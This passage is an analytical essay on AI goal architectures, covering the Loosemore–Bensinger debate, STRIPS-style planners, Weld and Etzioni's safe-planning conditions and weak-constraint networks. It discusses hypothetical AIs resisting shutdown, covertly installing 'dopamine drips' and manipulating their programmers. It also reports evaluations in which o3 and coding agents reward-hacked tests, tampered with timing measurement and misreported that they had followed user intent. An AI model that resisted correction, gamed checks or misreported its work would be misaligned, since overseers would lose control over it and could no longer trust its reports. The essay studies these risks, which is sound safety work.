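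Loosemore's objection to the word "inevitable" is stronger. In 2014 he counted no general-purpose CLAI systems, compared with about seven billion human minds, which he thinks work on different principles. With no examples of such a machine, predictions about it had to rest on theory. So did predictions about his own alternative, since he acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had built an AGI that way either.

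### Goal stacks and utility functions in the risk arguments

Loosemore defines a CLAI as a machine that both breaks written goals into subgoals and maximises a utility function. Omohundro's argument relies mainly on utility maximisation.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 talk, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers, genetic algorithms or something else. He openly states the assumption that Mark called hidden, at least in this talk.

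His example is a robot that plays chess. It plays no more games if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. Suppose its utility function counts wins, and it expects to win 900 more games if it stays on. If resisting takes as long as winning 10 games, it expects 890 more wins by resisting and none by allowing the shutdown. The robot could decide to resist by comparing the two futures directly, without a stack or any subgoals.

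A planner like STRIPS would be less likely to resist being switched off. If its goal is to win one game, it stops once it has won. Even during the game, it would act to protect itself only if its operators listed being switched on as a condition and some action could secure that condition. STRIPS assumes that whatever an action doesn't mention stays the same, so it would plan as if it will still be running at the end.

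A utility maximiser with the same goal might score 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If it has a 90% chance of winning when it stays on, and a 5% chance of someone switching it off before the game ends, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Preventing the shutdown would raise this to 0.9, so it has a reason to try even though winning one game is a limited goal. This motive comes from maximising, so the program has it even if it never writes "stay switched on" as a subgoal.

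Omohundro expects AIs to become maximisers even if their designers build them differently. He bases this on the economic result that an agent can be exploited if it doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving in a circle, using up time and energy without improving its position. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would look for all such weaknesses in itself and remove them unless doing so took too many resources.

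Omohundro also expects such an AI to write down its utility function. Its designers may at first leave its goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm", but the AI has to make them clear so that its future versions will serve them. This is the closest he comes to Loosemore's picture of an explicit goal at the root of the machine, although a written utility function still isn't a goal stack. Omohundro presents the explicit goal as a result of self-improvement, whereas Loosemore says he assumed it from the start.

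Critics have challenged the claim that an agent must maximise utility to avoid exploitation. The LessWrong post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* cites an argument that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking every possible state of the world, as long as it refuses any action that would complete a losing series. In the three-cities example, the agent could drive from Memphis to Chicago and on to New York, then avoid going in circles by refusing the last leg back to Memphis, all without changing its odd preferences.

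The same post points out that chess programs choose only among legal moves. This is why they never hack their way out of the game, even though they play far better than any human. A system that maximises a number will therefore develop Omohundro's drives only if it also considers actions in the wider world and predicts that some of them, such as protecting itself, will raise its score.

Every AI has a utility function in some sense, whether or not its programmers wrote one, as some defenders of utility functions argue. But that sense is too weak to support the risk arguments. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. It could be described as maximising a function that gives 1 to that option and 0 to all the others. This gives us no reason to think the AI would resist being switched off, because it ignores the consequences of its actions.

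Humans are a harder case, because they plan ahead and change the world in many ways. One participant in the discussion of *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* doubts that any general intelligence must behave like a single-minded maximiser, since people don't seem to. But a participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals* thinks an agent couldn't get many difficult things done in a complex environment without forming goals and subgoals. Both could be right, since people form subgoals all the time without pursuing one thing above everything else.

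Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning system NARS, takes a similar position. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, he agrees that an AGI is very likely to derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, but calls this "only half of the story". NARS can hold many goals at once, and a goal of acquiring resources has to compete with the others. Omohundro's warning is consistent with this, since he predicts sociopathic behaviour only "without explicit goals to the contrary".

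## Does a vague top-level goal settle what the system will do?

A vague goal doesn't settle what a planner will do. The planner works with the operators and tests that programmers connect to the goal, and different programmers could connect very different ones to the same English phrase. Loosemore used this ambiguity to challenge Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will have a drive to improve themselves. A precise goal removes the ambiguity but can still lead to harm, because the planner ignores anything the goal leaves out.

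### "Improve Thyself"

Loosemore's argument, from his mailing-list exchange with Mark, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A goal-stack machine can have a basic drive to improve itself only if its top-level goal is a statement such as "Improve Thyself", written in its knowledge representation language.
2. Improvement is a vague concept, so the statement has indefinitely many possible interpretations.
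3. What the machine does depends on the interpretation, and the statement doesn't determine which one it will use.
4. Therefore, the goal leaves the machine's behaviour indeterminate.

He said the same about the goal "Be rational" and expected it to cause outbursts of random behaviour. He made an exception for narrow goals such as the red pyramid. In his view, people assumed the design would scale up to vague goals, but nobody had tried this in a system with general intelligence.

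In his 2014 paper, Loosemore makes a similar point about single symbols. A machine may reach a conclusion that contains the symbol [infelicity], but he doubts that it could identify an infelicity in the world with certainty. On(R, G) is easier to check, because a camera can show whether the pyramid is on the block.

Mark replied that "Improve Thyself" was indeterminate only because Loosemore had given it no criteria for success. He proposed telling the system to improve itself so that it is more capable of achieving whatever goals someone specifies later. He thought the best way for it to do this was to become more intelligent and more friendly, and he defined friendliness as the ability to achieve goals in a world with other agents.

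Mark also expected self-improvement to arise as a subgoal of almost any major goal. This weakens Loosemore's first premise, because a subgoal gets its standard of success from the goal beneath it in the stack. If the top-level goal is On(R, G) and the pyramid keeps slipping, a better grip counts as an improvement but a larger vocabulary doesn't. Loosemore's argument applies only when the vague goal is at the bottom of the stack, with no other goal to set its standard.

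### Writing the goal out by hand

We can test both positions with the goal-stack algorithm. Suppose the only item on the stack is Improved, which is false. The program looks for an operator with Improved on its add list. If nobody has written one, the program stops without a plan rather than behaving randomly.

A programmer could replace Improved with three goals that must be true together: Faster, KnowsMore and FewerErrors. Each still needs an operator that adds it. Suppose the program currently double-checks its results (Checking), there is a file F that it hasn't read (Unread(F)), and somebody has found an error E in its code (Found(E)). The programmer writes five operators:

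| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrderChip | None | None | Delivered |
| InstallChip | Delivered | Delivered | Faster |
| SkipChecks | Checking | Checking | Faster |
| ReadFile(x) | Unread(x) | Unread(x) | KnowsMore |
| FixError(x) | Found(x) | Found(x) | FewerErrors |

The shortest plan is SkipChecks, ReadFile(F), FixError(E). These three actions make all the goals true, so the program pops them and stops. Few people would call this self-improvement, since the program has read one file, corrected one error and no longer checks its own work.

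The programmer might add FewerErrors to the delete list of SkipChecks, since unchecked work probably contains more mistakes. The same plan would still succeed, because FixError comes later and makes FewerErrors true again.

With a fixed search rule, the program will produce this plan every time. Its behaviour is therefore determinate, but it depends on the operators rather than on the meaning of "improve". Loosemore is right that we can't predict the behaviour from the goal's wording alone, but this doesn't show that the machine would act at random.

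A machine with general intelligence might work out for itself what improvement involves, without a programmer listing the operators. Its behaviour would then depend on what it knew and how it reasoned, so its designers could find it much harder to predict. Loosemore's worry is more plausible for a machine like this than for STRIPS.

Mark's fuller wording also has to be made more specific before a program can use it. Suppose the program can choose between two new versions of itself. Version A solves 90% of block-stacking problems and 20% of navigation problems, while version B solves 60% of each. If both kinds of problem are equally common, B is better, because it solves 60% overall and A solves 55%. But A is better if four out of five problems are block-stacking, because it then solves 76% overall.

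The wording leaves the future goals unspecified, so it doesn't determine which version is better. Once somebody chooses the mix of problems, the program can rank the two versions, so Mark is right that criteria settle the question. But a longer sentence doesn't supply those criteria, and even a good scoring rule doesn't give the program a way to produce a better version.

TacAir-Soar, the program that flew simulated military aircraft, shows that a broad goal can work. The goal at the bottom of each simulated pilot's stack was "Carry out the mission", which on its own is about as vague as "Improve Thyself". But a briefing specified the mission, and programmers had written rules for flying it. They could write these rules because the pilots had a limited range of tasks. Doing the same for a machine that might have to do anything would be far harder.

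### What a goal's name contributes

"Improve" seems to tell us something about the machine because we know what the English word means. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". Programmers use mnemonic names to remember what a piece of code is for. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's summarised his point as being that wishful mnemonics describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

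*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the main passage from McDermott, whose examples are the names UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". He says the researcher should instead call it G0034 and then try to convince people that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

We can apply McDermott's test to the self-improving program. If we replace Improved with G0034, Faster with G0035 and so on throughout the program, the plan stays the same, because the planner only checks whether symbols match. The same is true of On(R, G). But a vision program can add On(R, G) to the list of facts when the pyramid is on the block, and the robot's arm can put the pyramid there. The vision program and the arm connect the symbol to real pyramids and blocks, whatever the symbol is called.

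Nothing in the example connects Faster to the program's actual speed. A programmer could make the connection by timing the program on a fixed set of problems and adding Faster only if the time falls. Faster would then stand for speed on those problems. Similarly, if a program adds HAPPY to its facts whenever it has told the user a joke, HAPPY records only that the program told a joke.

McDermott's point counts against part of Loosemore's argument too. Loosemore describes a machine that could interpret its goal in countless ways, but a simple planner doesn't interpret English at all. The people who write its operators have to choose what the goal means.

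McDermott didn't rule out that a symbol could deserve its name, but he thought the researcher who chose the name had to prove it. The same issue comes up with newer systems. Mitchell cites DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the "goal" of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was to beat the best human players. She accepts that experts may mean this as shorthand, but argues that it can still influence how they think about their systems.

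In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make a stronger accusation about words such as "agent" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. They use "glosslighting" to mean benefiting from the everyday meaning and then falling back on the technical one when somebody objects.

Distrust of names can also go too far. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats it as a mistake to credit these models with stable, human-like goals, but it also rejects the opposite argument, that a model can't understand anything because it only predicts the next piece of text. To apply McDermott's test to either claim, we would have to look at what the system can do.

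### Precise goals that leave things out

A clear goal can still be a bad instruction. A goal is vague if careful people would disagree about when the machine has achieved it, as they might with "Improve Thyself". They would agree about On(R, G), but that goal still omits something important if they would be unhappy with one of the ways to achieve it, such as one that knocks over a tower of bricks.

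*AI risk, new executive summary*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a spam filter whose task is to reduce the number of spam messages people receive. The messages are easy to count, but a very powerful filter could also reduce their number by shutting down the internet or killing all the spammers. People assume that "filter out the spam" excludes such methods, but the post argues that programmers would have to spell out every such limit for an AI. One commenter points out that nobody knows the full list of limits.

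Making a goal more precise can make an omission worse. A person who hears "tidy up the disk" will probably keep important files, because tidying usually means keeping what matters. "Reduce disk use below 90%" is easier to check but no longer suggests keeping those files. A planner like STRIPS cannot notice and correct this mistake, though a more capable machine might.

In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) argues that planners lack the reasons behind their goals. In his example, a planner has to put a triangular block, D, on block A. To the person who set the goal, D is the roof of a house, meant to keep out the rain. The planner has only the goal, and the reason stays "in the head of the researcher".

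Cox wants agents to infer an explanation that connects each goal with the problem it solves. An agent that knew the roof was meant to keep out the rain might realise that a roof with a hole in it was no good, even though On(D, A) was true. But the explanation could also be incomplete. Knowing the roof's purpose wouldn't stop the agent from breaking the windows while lifting the roof into place.

### Weld and Etzioni's safe planner

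In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to fill such gaps with rules that apply to every goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" begins with two machines that follow their orders exactly. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to reduce disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

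Weld and Etzioni propose two kinds of condition. A *dont-disturb* condition protects something throughout the plan. For a condition C and a plan of n actions, the rule is:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every j from 1 to n

W₀ describes the world at the start, and Wⱼ describes it after action j. The symbol θ stands for any choice of particular objects, such as a certain file. The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the statement on the right true. In words, if C is true of something at the start, no action may make it false.

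To protect the documents, the condition C would be "x is on tape or x is still a file". The agent may then delete a file only if it is backed up on tape. The rule doesn't require the agent to fix what is already wrong. For example, if the agent must not make private files readable and one is already readable at the start, the agent can leave it that way.

A *restore* condition is weaker and applies only at the end of the plan:

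if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The agent has to put things back as they were unless the user's goal, G, requires the change. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search for a message, but it should compress them again afterwards.

The two conditions have different priorities. *Dont-disturb* overrides the user's goal, so the agent must refuse an order that it can't carry out safely. The user's goal overrides *restore*, so the agent will leave a mess if there is no other way to obey.

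To enforce *dont-disturb*, the planner checks every effect of an action before adding the action to the plan. If an effect might break a condition, the planner has four options:

| Option | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The action makes a file readable, but it was readable before |
| Confront | The harm happens only in certain circumstances | Moving a file would overwrite another of the same name, so the planner first makes sure there isn't one |
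| Evade | The planner can keep the condition true in another way | The planner backs up a file before deleting it |
| Refuse | None of the other options works | The planner rejects the action and looks for another |

Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because deletion always removes the file. If it chooses to evade, it adds the subgoal of having paper.tex on tape. It then plans to copy the file to tape and delete it from the disk, which frees the space without losing the document.

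Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the conditions. But refusing actions can force the planner to search much further for a safe plan, and in some cases the search might never end.

For *restore*, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring any mess, and then adds clean-up goals. Cleaning up can cause new messes, for instance if the agent wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner also checks the clean-up actions. If it can't achieve one clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

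This method can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one that leaves a permanent mess, it won't go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni hadn't seen this happen in the cases they investigated, partly, they say, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to undo.

A utility function could also penalise damage, as in the earlier example of the fallen tower. Weld and Etzioni chose conditions instead because a planner that looks for the best plan may have to compare every possible plan. Their planner stops at the first plan that achieves the goal and meets the conditions. But it can't make trade-offs, so it would reject a plan that broke a *dont-disturb* condition in a trivial way, even if the benefit were enormous.

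The method also doesn't limit how much of a resource the agent uses up. A cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, but shouldn't break all of them. Weld and Etzioni suggest a further condition requiring the agent to use as little as possible, but they warn that the agent might again have to examine every plan.

The basic method also doesn't cover Asimov's clause about inaction. An agent that does nothing satisfies every *dont-disturb* condition, even while a person is deleting her own files by mistake. Weld and Etzioni consider extending the conditions to other people's actions, but the agent wouldn't know what those people were trying to do. It might tidy up while they were still working, or neglect useful work to keep watching for danger. Weld and Etzioni also expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

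The most serious limitation is that the planner can detect only the harms in its operator descriptions. A condition that protects the tower of bricks does nothing unless some operator's listed effects include knocking it over. Programmers must list each effect by hand, which Weld and Etzioni call "unpalatable" but standard. They also assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects.

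Their examples work because "file", "on tape" and "compressed" are easy for a computer to check. A condition that used Asimov's word, such as *dont-disturb*(Unharmed(x)), would be as vague as "Improve Thyself". Somebody would have to decide what counts as harm and record which actions cause it before the planner could enforce the condition.

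## Would a capable system act on a goal it knows was written wrongly?

Weld and Etzioni's planner can't notice that a goal leaves something out. A far more capable machine might understand what its programmers meant and see that they had written something else. Loosemore argues that no coherent machine would go ahead with the goal as written. His critics think it would, because understanding a mistake doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to correct it.

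### The dopamine drip

In 2012, Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a similar story by Luke Muehlhauser, in which a machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore calls this kind of machine the Maverick Nanny.

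The machine might be confused and believe that people want the drip. Loosemore dismissed this in an earlier article, arguing that a machine so muddled about pleasure would misunderstand much else, such as which end of a weapon to point at an enemy, and would never become powerful. His 2014 paper quotes a similar objection from Bill Hibbard to Yudkowsky's story about smiley faces. Hibbard complained that the AI had to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

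The harder case is a machine that knows people would hate the drips and that its programmers never intended them, but plans to install them anyway.

### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore argues that this machine is logically incoherent:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. It has strong evidence that the drip plan is a mistake. Its programmers say so, and the plan conflicts with much of what it knows.
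3. It goes ahead anyway, so it treats its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. The machine therefore knows that it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible.
5. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction.

He gives several reasons for the first step. Abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information can overturn old conclusions, and probability estimates can be wrong. Changes to the machine's reasoning methods can have unexpected effects. The machine also has to cut its searches short, and its answer may depend on where it stops.

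Loosemore says he assumes only that the machine has to be consistent, not that it shares human values. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself around many weak constraints instead of a single explicit goal.

In the 2015 version of the essay, Loosemore adds an argument about the machine's development. If it ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has probably ignored evidence many times before, so he asks how it could have become superintelligent.

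He gave a simpler example in the discussion that followed. A gardening AI has to pick some strawberries, and its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows it will deliver only smears of charcoal, and the people in the kitchen are protesting.

This example supports Loosemore if the goal is to deliver edible strawberries. In that case, the AI can tell from its own knowledge that the plan will fail, and a machine that ignored such mistakes would fail at almost everything. But if the goal as written is to raise people's dopamine, the drip achieves it.

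### "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care"

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Loosemore's earlier article in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He points out that a wish can turn out badly even if the genie is not stupid, weak or hostile. The genie may understand exactly what the wisher meant but have no motive to provide it.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett stresses that the AI in Bensinger's genie argument pursues its objective all too faithfully. It is indifferent only to the intention behind that objective.

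Bensinger argues that adding the instruction "do what we meant" would not reliably fix a wrongly written goal. Programmers have to write the goal into an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed, before it can understand such an instruction. They therefore have to give the seed some test for "what we meant". If the test is slightly wrong, the later superintelligence inherits the error, even though it is clever enough to see it.

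A superintelligence that could rewrite its goal would use its present goal to decide whether to do so. Suppose its goal is for as many people as possible to have high dopamine. It expects 8 billion such people if it keeps this goal and 2 billion if it adopts the goal its programmers meant, so it has a reason to keep its present goal.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares this with contraception. People who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction don't then decide that contraception is wrong. The comparison shows that intelligent beings can understand where a desire came from without changing it, but not that every intelligent machine has to work this way.

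### Can a goal be mistaken?

Readers of Loosemore's 2015 essay made a similar objection in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion on LessWrong. One commenter says Yudkowsky never imagined an AI that was certain of its conclusions. In the commenter's account, the AI would listen to the protests, update its beliefs, and even accept that its programmers now regarded the goal as a mistake. But its behaviour would hardly change, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want.

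Another commenter suggests that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for the doctrine. The machine can doubt any of its beliefs, but its goal isn't a belief, so the machine has no way to find that the goal is false.

In the red pyramid example, the goal On(R, G) did not contradict the fact that the pyramid was still on the table. Similarly, a machine can believe that nobody wants the drip and still have the goal of raising everyone's dopamine.

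In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes a related difficulty, which is that a system seems to need some further standard to judge one final value against another. The commenter who proposed "goal infallibility" gives the example of an AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. The programmers could convince it that it had misunderstood them, but nobody could convince it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

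Loosemore replied that following the literal goal despite massive contrary evidence was exactly what he meant by the doctrine. He also reported that Omohundro had readily agreed at the 2014 symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs Omohundro wrote about. Loosemore's paper cites Muehlhauser and Helm's description of a "Golem Genie", which recognises only precise rules and violates common sense. But a machine can follow rules literally without believing it is infallible.

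Another commenter noticed that Loosemore had described two different machines. One does something foolish because it can't consider that its reasoning might be wrong. The other knows the action is foolish, but its design compels it to continue. Loosemore saw no substantial difference between them and said he had meant something close to the second.

A machine would have contradictory beliefs if it knew its reasoning was fallible and also believed that its conclusions couldn't be wrong. But Loosemore's critics describe a machine that knows its goal is a poor statement of what people meant, which involves no contradiction, so his charge of logical incoherence fails against it.

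His argument about how the machine developed has the same weakness. A machine with the goal of raising dopamine has good reason to correct its factual errors, because they would make its plans fail. It might also behave well while it is weak, because telling jokes and cooking good meals may be its best way to raise dopamine before it can install drips.

A more modest version of Loosemore's claim is still defensible. He told the commenters that some planning methods would produce the behaviour his critics predict, but he thought these methods were too erratic to produce a superintelligence. That is a prediction about which designs will work, so logic alone can't settle it.

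### Where the goal gets its meaning

One participant responded to the talk of infallible goals by asking "Which AI?" Much of the dispute does depend on how the machine is built, especially on whether its goal has a fixed meaning of its own or draws on everything the machine has learned.

Suppose programmers define "happy" as having dopamine above a certain level. They store this definition with the goal, where learning can't change it. The machine may have learned everything people have written about happiness, but it uses this knowledge only to predict which plans will raise dopamine.

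In the alternative design, the goal contains the word "happy", and the machine looks up what it means in the same knowledge base that it uses for conversation. At first, the machine may know little more than that happy people smile and have high dopamine. The two designs respond differently as they learn:

| What the machine learns | Goal with a fixed definition | Goal that uses the shared knowledge base |
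|---|---|---|
| A drip raises dopamine more than anything else does | Plans to put everyone on a drip | Considers the drip, because its idea of happiness is still crude |
| People would fight to avoid the drip | Plans to install the drips in secret | Treats this as evidence that the drip wouldn't make people happy |
| By "happy", the programmers meant that people's lives go well | Expects the programmers to interfere and prepares for it | Corrects its idea of happiness and drops the plan |

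With the fixed definition, new knowledge changes the machine's plan but not its goal, as Bensinger predicts. With the shared knowledge base, better understanding also changes the goal, which is much closer to what Loosemore expects. The dopamine drip is therefore a risk of some designs, not an inevitable result of intelligence.

A goal stack could belong to either kind of machine. STRIPS tests On(R, G) against the same list of facts that it uses for planning, so improving the vision software that supplies those facts would also change which scenes satisfy the goal. In this respect, STRIPS is closer to the shared design than a machine with a built-in dopamine test is. But STRIPS can't learn a better meaning of "on" by itself.

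Even the shared design needs a fixed rule that the machine should pursue whatever "happy" turns out to mean. One commenter argues that if an AI can change its mind about what to value, the process it uses to do so is its real, fixed value. Another objects that this stretches the word "value", because a program that crashes is also following its code, but nobody would say that its goal was to crash.

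Under the shared design, errors in the machine's knowledge can spread to its goal. If the machine read a persuasive book claiming that happiness is nothing but dopamine, it might return to the drip. A fixed definition would protect a good goal from such errors, but it would equally prevent a bad goal from being corrected.

### Why sharing knowledge isn't enough

In *Learning values versus learning knowledge* (2016), Stuart Armstrong argues that a machine may learn a concept less faithfully once the concept is part of its goal. An AI that talks to people will probably learn what "chocolate bar" means, because an accurate concept is useful. But if programmers tell the AI to create chocolate bars and give it an incomplete definition, it has a reason to choose whatever meaning is easiest to satisfy, such as "any collection of more than one atom". It can still keep a separate, accurate concept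 for understanding people.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Loosemore replied that Armstrong had rigged the example by leaving the definition incomplete. He said that all definitions are incomplete and that people cope well with them. His one exception was teenagers, who might claim to have taken out the garbage because the wastebasket in their own room is empty.

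He is right that incomplete definitions are normal. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) repeats an old example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the answer is yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A reasonable person would know the question was about drinking water. But the fact that people understand vague requests doesn't show that a machine will fill the gaps the same way.

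Suppose people have labelled a thousand descriptions of ordinary lives as happy or unhappy, and none of the descriptions involves a dopamine drip. Two ideas of happiness fit all the labels: high dopamine, and a life that the person would choose. If the machine adopts whichever idea is easier to satisfy, it will choose high dopamine. If its goal is to find the idea that best predicts people's answers, it can describe the drip, ask people whether that is happiness, and reject the dopamine idea when they say no.

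Armstrong therefore thinks connecting the goal to the knowledge base isn't enough. Programmers also have to make sure the labels in the goal "converge to the meaning that we desire them to have". One critic called this a nitpick, since it only means connecting the two in the right way. But Armstrong's point is that nobody had shown how to do that, though he allows that it might turn out to be easy.

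Having an AI ask people what its goal means creates another problem, because the AI could change the people. Yudkowsky thought it would be an extremely good idea for an AI to check its code against what its programmers intended. But he warned that an AI trying to maximize their satisfaction with the code might do better by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check with its programmers would rewire them before asking. He said designers could give the check priority over efficiency.

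The answer depends on whether the programmers' approval is a goal or a precondition for acting. If the machine tries to maximize approval, rewiring the programmers may score highest. If it must get approval before it acts, it needs their permission to rewire them too, and they would refuse. Loosemore's reply works for this second kind of check, which overrides the goal as Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* conditions do. However, the programmers have to understand the plan they are approving, and the check has to cover everything the machine could do to influence them, including describing the plan misleadingly.

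### Evidence from language models

Bensinger and Loosemore argued about machines that nobody had built. Language models have since provided some evidence, although their programmers don't give them a hand-written definition of happiness.

Barnett argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, made part of the problem look easier. It could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in text about as well as an ordinary person, and it usually did what people intended rather than just what they literally said. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AIs to be unable to understand human values, but he says its researchers did expect it to be hard to write down a function that captures those values. In his view, a model that can reliably tell good outcomes from bad ones is close to being such a function. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it judges to be good.

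Later models sometimes acted against intentions that they could describe correctly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. In one case, o3's code found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the system from measuring the true running time. METR, which evaluates AI models, then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

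On another task, METR added instructions such as not to cheat or to solve the problem as intended. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, even in 14 of 20 where the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

METR found such cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on a broader set of tasks, though it may have missed some cases. On some tasks where o3 cheated, it reliably said it had acted as the user intended.

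*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found the same gap between knowledge and action in five models. The coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification, and some cheated by adding a special case to pass it. In 454 of the 467 cheating episodes (97%), the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning.

These results count against Loosemore's view that a capable system couldn't knowingly act against what people meant. They support Bensinger's distinction between understanding an intention and having a motive to follow it, but they don't show that the models keep a written goal separate from their knowledge. METR suggests instead that the models behaved this way because training rewarded them for high scores, including scores they got by cheating. The extra instructions told o3 what the user wanted, which it already knew on many tasks.

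## Would many weak constraints give an AI steadier motives?

Many weak constraints would protect an AI if any one motive failed, but much less if an error affected many motives together or if learning gradually changed them all. Loosemore proposed this kind of design as his alternative to the goal stack. On the mailing lists he called it a motivational-emotional system (MES), and by 2014 he had made it part of a broader design called swarm relaxation.

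### How the units settle

A weak constraint is a preference that other preferences can outweigh. In Loosemore's 2014 paper, a swarm relaxation system consists of many small units, which may have no meaning on their own. Each unit keeps adjusting its state to satisfy as many as it can of the weak constraints linking it to other units.

Loosemore (2011) compares a system of many weak constraints to a soup of atoms and molecules that join into larger structures. The senses fix the states of some units, such as those connected to the eye, and other units settle around them. Motives work similarly, as a diffuse collection of units that push the rest of the system to want certain things and pursue them in certain ways.

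Loosemore gave no equations, but he likened the design to neural networks of the 1980s, which have a standard one. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a handbook chapter on these networks, treats each unit as a hypothesis and each connection as a constraint between two hypotheses. The energy of the network is:

E = −(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ aᵢinputᵢ + Σ aᵢbiasᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, from 0 (reject the hypothesis) to 1 (accept it). The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if hypotheses i and j support each other and negative if they conflict, and it is larger in magnitude for more important constraints. The first sum counts each pair of units once. The input is outside evidence for a hypothesis, and the bias is how strongly the network tends to accept it without any evidence. The part in brackets, called the goodness, measures how well the network satisfies all its constraints together, and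 it rises as the energy falls.

Each unit adds up only the support and opposition it gets from its neighbours, its input and its bias, so it doesn't need the network's total goodness. It raises its activation if the sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative. If the units update one at a time, the total goodness never falls, and the network stops changing when no unit can raise it further.

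The handbook's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. The network has 16 units, two for each corner. Units that fit the same view support their neighbours with a weight of 0.4, rival units oppose each other with a weight of −0.6, and every unit has a bias of 0.2. If the network settles on one view, eight units are on, with 12 supporting connections between them, so the goodness is 12 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 = 6.4.

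Suppose something flips one corner to the other view. The unit that went off still has three supporters and now has one active rival, so it receives 3 × 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8 and comes back on. The unit that replaced it receives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and goes off, which returns the network to its state before the flip.

The network can't repair every disturbance. If the upper four corners flip together, each of the new units has two supporters and no active rivals, so it receives 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 and stays on. The network is then stuck with half of each view and a goodness of only 4.8. The rule guarantees a state that changing any single unit can't improve, but that state may not be the best overall.

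Random noise can help the network escape a poor state. The handbook describes networks with a "temperature", T, that sets how often units act against the support they receive. If such a network runs for long enough, the odds of finding it in one state rather than another are e^((G₁ − G₂)/T), where G₁ and G₂ are the goodness of each state. For states with goodness 6.4 and 4.8, the odds favour the better state by about 5 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and almost 9 million to 1 at 0.1. But a network at low temperature can take a very long time to leave a poor state, so the usual method is to start at a high temperature and lower it slowly.

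### Loosemore's case for stability

Loosemore argues that a motive spread over thousands of constraints doesn't depend on any single sentence that could go wrong. Suppose an AI's only rule is to find a plan that people would say they understand if someone explained it to them. The AI might manipulate people into saying so. Loosemore expects that in a swarm relaxation system, manipulation would conflict with a vast number of constraints about deception and harm, so nobody would have to anticipate the loophole.

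In 2011 Loosemore added that an AI that starts out broadly sympathetic to people couldn't develop bizarre new motives, because they would break too many constraints. It would always settle back towards "a large global attractor", a state the system returns to from many others. He thought the constraints would also protect its motives against physical damage, and that a cosmic ray was as unlikely to give it a working set of violent motives as to give a person a working third arm.

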